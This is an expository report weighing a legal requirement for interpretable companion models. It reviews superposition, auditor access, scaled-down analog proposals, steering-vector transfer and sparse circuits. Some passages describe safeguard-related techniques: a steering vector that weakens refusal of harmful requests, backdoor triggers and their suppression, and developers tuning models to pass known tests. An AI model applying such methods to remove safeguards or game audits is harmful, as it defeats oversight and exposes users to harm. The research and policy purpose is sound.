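# Should AI developers be required to publish interpretable companion models alongside deployed ones?

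## What a companion model is and why one might be required

An interpretable companion model is a second AI model that a developer would publish, or give to auditors, so that outsiders can study it in place of the deployed model, which customers use but the developer keeps closed. Most of the leading commercial models run on the developer's computers, and customers only send requests and receive answers. Regulators, researchers and customers therefore know these models mainly from their answers and from what the developer writes about them.

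Publishing a companion model would be a middle course between publishing the deployed model and publishing nothing. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring every laboratory that releases a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to release a scaled-down copy too. Researchers at OpenAI have instead trained small models whose internal connections a person can partly trace, but they did so for research and proposed no legal requirement. Whether the law should require a companion depends on what the inside of a model is like and how much of it outsiders can already see.

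### Weights, activations and superposition

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. The model converts the text of a request into numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies them by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the results on. The last layer produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next.

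The stored numbers are the weights. In a common kind of layer, a single unit, or neuron, computes

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights on them, b is one more stored number, and a is the neuron's activation. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same for every user. Activations last only as long as the calculation, and each new input produces new ones. In a dense network, the ordinary kind, every neuron has a connection to every neuron in the next layer, and each connection has its own weight.

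OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how engineers design the rules of training and the model then adjusts billions of weights until it masters a task. The result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, record every activation and change any number to see what happens, but the weights don't come with an explanation of what each number is for. Some neurons can be understood individually by noting what they respond to. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarks that in large language models it seems rare for a neuron to match one clean property of the input. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a typical example of a neuron that fires for city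 names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

The main proposed explanation is superposition. A "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a passage being in French. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this because a feature can be a pattern of activation across many neurons (a direction in activation space) rather than a single neuron.

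Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

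The pentagon arrangement works only when few features are present at the same time, as a little arithmetic shows. If the five directions W₁ to W₅ have length one and the features have strengths x₁ to x₅, the network holds only the sum h = x₁W₁ + … + x₅W₅, and it reads feature j back by taking the product Wⱼ · h. When feature 1 alone is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1. The readings for its two neighbours on the pentagon are cos 72°, about 0.31, and those for the two far corners are cos 144°, about −0.81. The max(0, …) step removes the negative readings and a slightly negative b removes the 0.31s, so the network recovers the right answer, but with a weaker signal. When features 1 and 3 are both present with strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, has a reading of 0.62.

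Language seems to meet that condition, since any one sentence touches on very few of the things a model knows about. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Larger networks also have more room than the two-dimensional picture suggests. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues suggested that the networks people use may be noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones. Their evidence came from toy networks, though, and they called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

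If the hypothesis is even roughly right, a file of weights lists neurons and connections but not the features that would make sense to a reader, because those features are spread across them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover such features and reverse-engineer the computations that link them. OpenAI judged in 2025 that the field had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning, though it could in principle give a more complete explanation.

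### Who the auditors are and what they can see

These outsiders are mostly auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading developer as rigorous third-party checking of its safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Bodies that do this sort of work include government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, and commercial firms such as Accenture.

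The conclusions auditors can draw about a model depend on what they can access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted and extended them for AI.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs | Test sets, hand-made attacks |
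| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or a few activations | Attacks that follow the probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any procedure on the model, run indirectly, with no means of copying the weights | Interpretability work, fine-tuning (further training), attacks that use gradients (how the output shifts with small changes inside) |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning, without restriction | All of the above, and a copy of the weights |
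| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Review of how the developer made the model |

Black-box access is the weakest of these, and Casper and colleagues give several reasons why it can mislead. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so testers must guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A system can also pass simple statistical checks for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, argues that auditors should have at least black-box access because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. A companion model, by contrast, lets the auditor see everything inside it, but that model is not the one deployed.

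In practice, auditors have seldom had more than the minimum access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators could only query a model through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach it. The deepest access that any listed outside evaluator received to OpenAI's GPT-5 was also through an API, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), although some of that access was to versions with the safety filters off or without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Evaluators also get little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate"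 access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues read its lowest standard as compatible with black-box queries and minimal information.

In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports, and California set up a register that anyone offering AI audits must be on. In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". In December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on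 embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what an auditor inside a company may look at.

### Three conditions for a companion

A model is a companion if it meets three conditions. Outsiders can run it on any input and observe what it does. Its developer offers it as evidence about a particular deployed model. It is easier to study than that deployed model.

The condition about evidence matters most because it supplies a claim that can turn out to be false. Once a developer has named the original model, outsiders can ask about the companion's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the original on a stated measure and a stated set of inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is how often a model gets new cases right. The difference matters for audits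 because a faithful companion also reproduces the original's mistakes. If a lender's deployed model wrongly turned down a group of sound applicants, a companion that approved them would be more accurate but useless to an auditor, who needs to see the fault. The same survey describes an explanation as both faithful to the decision-maker and comprehensible to people, which is close to what the conditions ask of a companion.

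Developers can tie a companion to its original in several ways, the most familiar of which is distillation. The developer runs the deployed model on many inputs and records its outputs, which for a language model are the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. A smaller model then trains on the same inputs and is penalized more the further its probabilities are from the recorded ones. Because this basic form of distillation compares only outputs, the smaller model can reach the same answers by a different internal route. Distillation by itself therefore gives an auditor who examines the companion's internals no assurance that the two models work alike.

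A model card is a borderline case of a companion model. It is a short document in which a developer describes a particular deployed model's purpose, training and test results. It is easier to study than the model, but it does not run, so readers learn only the answers to questions the developer thought of or was willing to ask, and cannot investigate new ones. Casper and colleagues class model cards as a limited form of outside-the-box information.

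An open-weight model becomes a companion only when its developer declares which deployed model it represents and in what respects. A company may publish the weights of one model for commercial reasons while selling access to a larger related model, and researchers may learn a good deal from the published one. Upadhyay and colleagues treat Meta's LLaMA models, first released in 2023, as a natural experiment for their proposal, and count more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA derivatives for safety or interpretability work. But a company that releases a model this way doesn't claim that it represents a particular closed model, and breaks no promise if the two differ.

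Many current models write out a chain of intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. This reasoning has one advantage over any companion model, which is that it comes from the deployed model itself. OpenAI regards it as informative about worrying behaviour such as deception, but brittle to rely on fully because it may stop being informative over time. The reasoning is also an output rather than a second model, so an auditor can read it but cannot inspect what produced it. Charnock and colleagues therefore count access to written reasoning as part of black-box access.

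The most awkward case is a small model that anyone can download but that is no more readable than the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest a companion 0.5% to 5% the size of the original, so a model with a trillion weights would have a companion with 5 to 50 billion. Researchers could run the smaller ones on ordinary hardware, without asking permission, and do every white-box experiment in the table above, but they would still be studying a dense network with billions of weights. Superposition might even be worse in the companion. Upadhyay and colleagues write that small networks pack many more features than they have neurons into superposition, while larger ones gradually give each feature its own direction. They use this to argue that the underlying features stay stable across sizes, but it also implies that shrinking a model can make its individual neurons harder to interpret.

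Part of the confusion comes from older kinds of model. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised readable types, and for these researchers often use size as a stand-in for complexity: a tree with four levels is easier to follow than one with forty. Neural networks do not behave this way. When OpenAI's researchers forced nearly all of a network's weights to zero, which left each neuron a few dozen connections, they found that making the network *bigger* as well as sparser gave more capable models with simpler internal circuits. (The models remained far smaller than frontier ones, and large parts of their computation are still unexplained.)

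"Easier to study" therefore covers two properties. A model can be small enough that researchers can get access to it and afford to study it, or it can be trained so that its internals are easier to interpret. This report counts either kind as a companion, but the two serve different purposes. A statute that required an "interpretable" companion but accepted any small model would ensure the first property but not the second.

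### The argument for a requirement

Developers can release companion models voluntarily. The case for requiring them resembles one that Brundage and colleagues make about audits. They argue that when only some companies take part, careful companies are at a disadvantage and the public remains exposed to the least careful ones. A developer with something to hide has the least reason to release a companion voluntarily. The full argument for a requirement needs six premises.

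1. Outsiders need evidence about a model's internals. This would be false if tests of outputs, together with documents, were enough to find every fault that ought to change a decision about the model.
2. Findings about a companion hold for the deployed model. This would be false if the two differed in the faults or mechanisms that matter, often enough that an auditor could not tell which findings carry over.
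3. Outsiders can check that the companion is a true one. This would be false if a developer could supply a flattering companion and no test open to outsiders would expose it.
4. The cost is proportionate. This would be false if making, checking and updating companions took more money and skilled labour than the evidence is worth.
5. Legitimate secrets survive. This would be false if competitors or attackers could recover from the companion what the developer is entitled to withhold.
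6. No available alternative does better. This would be false if some other arrangement, such as supervised access to the deployed model, gave better evidence for a similar cost and risk.

The advocates' case is most openly vulnerable in its premise that findings about the companion carry over to the deployed model. Upadhyay and colleagues call transfer from small models to large ones a "critical assumption" of their proposal, and they allow that some behaviour may appear only at the larger scale. The premise that outsiders can check the companion's faithfulness is separate. A companion could be entirely faithful, but if outsiders had no way to verify this, it would reassure only people who already trusted the developer.

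Several of the premises conflict. Findings from an exact copy of the deployed model would carry over perfectly, but publishing the copy would give away everything the developer wanted to protect. A small, generic model would protect those secrets, but researchers could learn little about the original from it. Making the companion readable can also make it less faithful, because it may end up doing the same job in a different way. A requirement would have to call for a companion that is similar enough to the deployed model to count as evidence about it, different enough to be safe to release, and still readable.

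How safe a companion model must be depends on who receives it. A companion that would leak too much on a public website might be acceptable to share with a few auditors bound by confidentiality, so the premise about secrets could hold for a confidential deposit even if it fails for publication. But auditors trusted with a confidential companion might also be allowed to see the deployed model itself, and METR's access at Anthropic makes that a more practical alternative than it was when Upadhyay and colleagues wrote in 2025.

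## Scaled-down copies of the deployed model

In a 2025 position paper at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, Upadhyay and three colleagues at the company Martian made the most detailed proposal for a companion requirement. They call the companion an analog model. Their argument depends on the empirical claim that safety methods developed on a small model also work on a much larger one. Most of the evidence they cite for this claim comes from models far smaller than any frontier model.

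### The terms of the proposal

The requirement would cover any laboratory whose model counts as a frontier model under existing frameworks such as the EU AI Act. The laboratory would give the analog the same architecture as the original or a closely matching one, train it on the same data with the same objectives, then distil it from the original. The proposal allows the analog to have between 0.5% and 5% of the original's parameters (in effect, weights), so that its size would not reveal the original's exact size. For example, if the analog had 8 billion parameters, the original could have anywhere from 160 billion to 1.6 trillion.

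The laboratory would publish the analog's weights one to three months after deploying the frontier model, leaving time to look for dangerous behaviour in the large model and add safeguards. It would also publish a model card, a general description of the training data, and the training or distillation scripts or equivalent documentation. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT would let anyone use and modify the model, though it could rule out military or surveillance uses. Before release, the laboratory would also have to check that the analog did not help people extract the original's capabilities or develop jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

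Laboratories would release analogs voluntarily in the first year, perhaps with incentives, and the law would require them to do so from the second year. Regulators could then fine a laboratory, suspend its future releases or publicize its failure to comply. The authors would base these powers on the Export Control Reform Act in the United States and on the AI Act's transparency rules in Europe. They estimate the direct cost at under $100,000 per analog, and they expect the size cap to protect trade secrets.

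These terms specify how a laboratory must make an analog, but not how closely the analog must match the original. Laboratories would report how and when they made it, and national AI safety institutes might verify the reports, but the proposal leaves measures of fidelity to future research. A laboratory could therefore comply even if its analog matched the original poorly.

### How a safety measure would reach the large model

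The proposal is for outsiders to develop safety measures on the analog and for developers to carry them over to the original. The main evidence offered that this can work concerns steering vectors. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of activations, called the hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A steering vector is a list of the same length that changes the model's behaviour when added to the hidden state.

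A vector from a small model cannot be used directly in a large one, because the two models' vectors differ in length. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the hidden state has 2,304 numbers in the 2-billion-parameter model and 3,584 in the 9-billion-parameter model. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) found a way to move vectors from one to the other.

They began by finding a vector in the small model. To weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests, they ran it on 128 harmless prompts and 128 harmful ones, recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

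v = (mean hidden state on harmless prompts) − (mean hidden state on harmful prompts)

Next they fitted a map between the two models. They ran the same large body of text through both, took the hidden states from layers at similar relative depths, and looked for the matrix A and offset p that made the average of

‖A·h_small + p − h_large‖

as small as possible. For these two models, A has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 8 million entries. What remains, in the simplest version, is to multiply the vector by A and add the result to the large model's hidden state while it writes:

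h_large → h_large + α·A·v

The number α sets the strength of the push. The offset cancels because v is a difference between two hidden states. Judging by 15 responses at each strength, the transferred vector affected refusals in the 9-billion-parameter model in the same way as a vector found directly in that model. This example removes a safeguard, but a negative α pushes the other way. Another vector, for mentions of dogs, changed a continuation about a new religion into one about a dog-catcher.

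### How far the experiments reach

Upadhyay and colleagues rely chiefly on two sets of experiments. One is from *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models* (2025), whose first author, Oozeer, also co-wrote the proposal. It studies a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. According to the proposal, Oozeer and colleagues found a vector that almost completely stopped the trigger from working in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then transferred it to a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, using a small neural network as the map instead of a matrix. In both models the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the result for vectors found directly in those models.

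The proposal reports similar success across seven behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But Bello and colleagues, describing the same work, note that Oozeer and colleagues trained the map on the same data they had used to find the vectors, and that plain matrices gave them mixed or negative results. A map made that way may not transfer a vector for a fault that nobody has yet collected data on.

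The other set comes from *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* by Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025). They fitted their map, A, without running any text through the models. A language model ends its calculation by comparing the last hidden state with one stored vector for each token. Lee and colleagues fitted A to these vectors for 100,000 tokens from each model. The map also worked in earlier layers. Their explanation is that each layer adds to the hidden state without replacing it, so an early push can still affect the end result.

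Researchers used vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to steer the 8-billion-parameter version, and measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. For example, a question about short-sightedness offered a choice between a million dollars today and a billion in a year. In most cases, strengthening the transferred vector changed the larger model's answers in much the same way as strengthening that model's own vector.

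The proposal describes these results more favourably than Lee and colleagues do. It puts the correlation between the models' token geometries above 0.9 from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found high correlations in most cases, but low ones within the Gemma 2 family and for the input vectors of the larger Llama models, which use separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens. They included the 70-billion-parameter model only in the comparison of token vectors, and the largest Llama they steered had 8 billion parameters. The low Gemma correlations may matter less than they seem to, because Bello and colleagues steered one Gemma 2 model with vectors from another by fitting the map on hidden states.

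The size gap is a bigger difficulty. The proposal calls for an analog no larger than 5% of its original, and none of these experiments used a small model within that limit. The more recent *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) did, mapping a vector from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into versions with up to 235 billion.

| Experiment | Small model (parameters) | Large model (parameters) | Small as share of large | What the vector changed |
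|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 1.5 and 3 billion | 33% and 17% | Backdoor and other behaviours |
| Lee and colleagues, Llama 3 | 1 and 3 billion | 8 billion | 13% and 38% | Multiple-choice answers |
| Bello and colleagues | 2 billion | 9 billion | 22% | Refusal, answers, topics |
| Vitenko, largest model | 1.7 billion | 235 billion | 0.7% | Length of reasoning |

Vitenko's vector discourages a model from stopping to doubt its work ("Wait, let me check"). In the largest model, it cut the length of the output on a set of mathematics problems by 35%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. Random vectors sent through the same map made the output longer, so the reduction came from this particular vector. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

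This is the best evidence that a steering vector can transfer between models as far apart in size as those in the proposal. But it concerns the length of reasoning, not deception or a backdoor, and all the models belong to one family. The size ratio also depends on whether one counts all parameters or only those used for each token. The 235-billion-parameter model uses only about 22 billion per token, and on that count the small model is nearly 8% of its size. The proposal does not specify which count its cap uses.

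### Carrying over a tool and carrying over a finding

Outsiders could find a steering vector on a published analog, but every later step needs the deployed model, and a customer or evaluator with only black-box access can't do any of them. Fitting the map requires the model's hidden states, or at least its stored token vectors. Applying the vector means changing the hidden state as the model runs. The strength also has to be tuned on the deployed model. Vitenko chose an α of 0.75 for two of the larger models and 1.5 for the largest. At an α of 2, the largest model kept generating until it hit its length limit in 39% of attempts.

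Outside researchers would therefore depend on the developer to test their vector on the deployed model. The proposal does not require the developer to test it or publish the results. Auditors with enough access to run the test themselves would have less use for the analog, because they could look for a vector directly in the deployed model. According to the proposal, finding one in a small model takes minutes.

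The analog would still help with methods that are expensive to develop. Vitenko's vector came from a pair of models trained to describe hidden states in words and to rebuild the states from those descriptions. Training the pair on a small model and mapping the resulting vector avoided repeating the process at each size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the mapped vector shortened output by 32%, compared with 27% for a vector Vitenko computed in that model by ordinary subtraction.

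In each of these cases, though, researchers transferred a tool from one model to the other. For a companion to serve as evidence, findings about it must also hold for the deployed model, and the steering experiments don't test that. Oozeer and colleagues' models all had the backdoor already, as trigger rates near 100% show, whereas an auditor with only the companion would need to find out whether the deployed model has a backdoor at all.

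Distillation will not necessarily copy such a thing into the analog. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which students were trained on number sequences from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. When the student was the same model as the teacher, its rate of showing a cat-related trait rose from 2% to about 68%. In students of other sizes from the same family, the rate changed by less than four percentage points, and in most it did not rise by even one. An analog would learn from much broader output than filtered number sequences, so the result is only a warning.

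In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) help separate tools from findings. They transferred steering vectors and probes between three models from different families, each with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes are directions that detect whether a concept such as truthfulness is present in the hidden state. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors did less well, with 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors.

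That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build detectors on a companion. But Sadeghi and Becker also built a probe to detect questions that a model could not answer correctly. It kept 89–96% of its performance after transfer, even though the models agreed only moderately on which questions those were. The probe worked in the new model and gave different answers there, as it should, so someone still has to run it on the deployed model to learn what it would report about that model.

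Vitenko found a related limit when using the small model's describer to read the hidden states of larger models. The descriptions mostly reflected the text that both models had read. They only weakly tracked how much more or less likely the larger model was than the small one to start expressing self-doubt, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. An auditor working from a companion model would most need to know about such differences.

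### Convergence and behaviour that appears only at scale

Upadhyay and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect transfer at untested model sizes. One is the Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, that neural networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world because the same regularities in the data shape all of them. If this is right, a concept that has a direction in the companion should have a matching direction in the original, and it should be possible to locate that direction with a fitted map. Bello and colleagues' success with Gemma is consistent with this hypothesis.

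However, the hypothesis is that models grow more alike as they get larger, which gives more reason to expect two frontier models to resemble each other than to expect either to resemble a copy at 1% of its size. Also, a matrix that maps the smaller Gemma's 2,304 numbers into the larger one's 3,584 dimensions can reach at most 2,304 of those dimensions. If the larger model represents something entirely within the remaining 1,280, no vector from the smaller model will map onto it. Bello and colleagues ask at what scale transfer breaks down, and consider it unclear whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

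The proposal's other theoretical reason is that capabilities improve smoothly with size. But a capability can improve smoothly and still be almost absent in a small model. Suppose a frontier model can reliably break into computer networks and its analog almost never succeeds. Even if the capability improved gradually between the two sizes, a researcher studying the analog would find hardly any of the behaviour to study.

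The authors accept part of this objection and grant that research on transfer from weak models to strong ones is at an early stage. They propose continued testing, exchanges of results between laboratories, academics and regulators, and regular policy reviews. They also ask for systematic studies of whether abilities such as step-by-step reasoning carry over, and Vitenko's experiment is a partial example of one. The delay before release would also give the laboratory time to examine the frontier model itself for dangerous emergent behaviour.

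These replies make a reasonable research plan, but the testing requires access to the frontier models. The timetable is also short, since release would become compulsory after one year even if the studies had not yet confirmed the assumption the requirement depends on.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

As further support the authors cite experiments by researchers at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model can usefully supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure, which later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*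 (2025) also uses, is the share of the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Burns and colleagues used small models from the GPT-4 series to supervise GPT-4. With a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 sets of language-classification questions. With the smallest supervisor, the median was only about 25%, though an extra training term that encourages the large model to trust its own confident answers raised it to nearly 80%. The proposal overstates this result. It says that a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters supervised GPT-4 and recovered over 90% of its performance on MMLU, APPS and TruthfulQA. GPT-2 itself was not one of the supervisors, and none of the tasks was writing programs, which is what APPS tests.

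Part of the discrepancy may come from using different measures. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, but reached 89% of the ceiling's performance.

The students did much worse at predicting which of several responses people will prefer, the task closest to how developers align chat models. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in practice.

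Even if these results held fully, they would be odd support for a companion model. A student model can outperform its supervisor only by not copying some of its mistakes, and the larger students copied fewer of them. That helps someone who wants to train a large model with a small one, but for an auditor it means that a large model can make different mistakes from a small one even after being trained to imitate it.

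### Small models that developers already release

The proposal's practical example is Meta's Llama family. The original Llama paper has about 15,800 citations and the most popular version has more than 7.7 million downloads, which shows that researchers and engineers will use open weights when they can get them. The proposal also states that Meta reports no measurable drop in its revenue from selling access to its models, but gives no source. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so its experience is weak evidence about companies that depend on selling access.

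The Llama models were also not scaled-down copies of a better product that Meta kept closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) recounts that Meta championed open frontier models for years. By August 2025, the company had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed.

Laboratories that keep their best models closed have also published smaller ones. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025). They were its first open language models in about five years and were less capable than GPT-5, which followed two days later. Google has gone further with its Gemma models. In June 2026 it introduced a version that runs on a laptop (Lacombe and Martins, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, 2026),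 and by August the family had passed a billion downloads (Farabet and Lacombe, *Inside the Gemmaverse*, 2026).

These releases meet much of the proposal, but none is explicitly tied to one deployed model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes the models as built from the same technology as Gemini, Google's closed family. "The same technology" could mean much less than the same data and objectives. Gemini also includes many models, so a researcher who finds a fault in Gemma can't tell which of them, if any, is likely to share it. The release of gpt-oss two days before GPT-5 does not show that it is a smaller version of GPT-5.

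A laboratory that already trains and publishes small models might need to change little to comply. For every frontier release, it would have to train a small model on the same data, distil it from the original, and name that original. Some advocates of open models would still object. AI Frontiers criticizes publishing only models that trail the frontier, because it leaves users and businesses dependent on a few companies for the most capable systems. An analog requirement would not end that dependence, since the size cap exists partly to keep the analog from competing with the original.

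## Sparse models and readable replacement parts

A scaled-down copy of a deployed model takes fewer resources to study, but its internals are just as densely connected. To make models more readable, a group at OpenAI trained small models from scratch with very few connections. Researchers at Anthropic kept an existing model and replaced some of its parts with approximations that people can interpret. Neither method yet gives outsiders a readable substitute for a whole frontier model, and the reasons differ.

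### Training a model with few connections

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that works on each token separately. Both blocks read from the hidden state and add their results to it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Each network started dense, and they reduced the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training or longer. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. In most parts of the network, they also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at once.

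A neuron that can read only a few of the numbers in the hidden state cannot use a concept spread thinly over all of them. Training therefore tends to store each concept in one or a few places, which makes superposition less of an obstacle.

To see which parts of a model do a given job, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they pruned as much of the network as they could while holding the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. What remains is a circuit. Its nodes are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to the hidden state, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

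"Removing" a node means freezing its activation at its average over the training text, so that it no longer responds to the input. A search procedure picks the nodes to freeze by weighing the loss on the task against the number of nodes left.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, which means the two models predicted code equally well overall. When the researchers ran the reverse test, freezing only the few nodes in a circuit and leaving the rest of the network running, performance on the task fell severely. The sparse models needed far more computation than dense ones to become as capable.

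### The quote-closing circuit

In one task, the model must predict whether a string in a program ends with a single or a double quote mark, which depends on the mark that opened it. Two neurons in the model's first MLP respond to the opening mark. One activates positively for either kind of mark, so it signals the start of a quote. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

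Later in the network, one attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head computes a key and a value for every token, and a query for the current token. It multiplies the query q by each key k and turns the products into shares that add up to one:

share of token t = exp(q·kₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ)

The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. In this circuit the first neuron supplies the key, the second supplies the value, and the query is always positive. For example, if q·k is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens, the opening mark gets a share of e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, so the output is close to the opening mark's value. The model closes with a double mark if the output is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

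The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and does the task almost perfectly. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, and the other 32 play no part in closing strings.

The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake. In Python, a list inside another list ends with two closing brackets. The sparse model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to underestimate the depth in long lists. It did, even without pruning, and closed nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

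This is the paper's most encouraging result for companion models. Reading one model let researchers find a fault in others they had trained separately. But it is only one case, involving bracket-counting in small models.

Gao and colleagues also spent about a day reading each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. The components of the bracket circuit had so many other connections that the researchers doubted anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. An auditor would usually have to suspect a behaviour and write a test for it before finding the circuit that produces it.

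### How much of a sparse model people can read

Pruning can also produce a circuit that the model does not use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on simple English stories. Their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10.

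Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using sentences that always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability. These circuits used a shortcut that the full model did not rely on.

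Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori's version set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Users of a published sparse model could catch some of these errors by running the circuit and the full model side by side on new inputs, as Drori did.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of choosing tasks. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions describing those places. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the description was that the current word is "import" or "from".

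To test a description, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the description applied. This had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the average loss. For example, if removing the weight raised the loss by 0.0004, restoring it at the described places could leave a rise of at most 0.0001. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%, and the description could apply to at most half of the text. In the strictest version, a description had to keep working reliably across ten new samples of text.

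| Model | Weights explained, one new sample | Weights explained, strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
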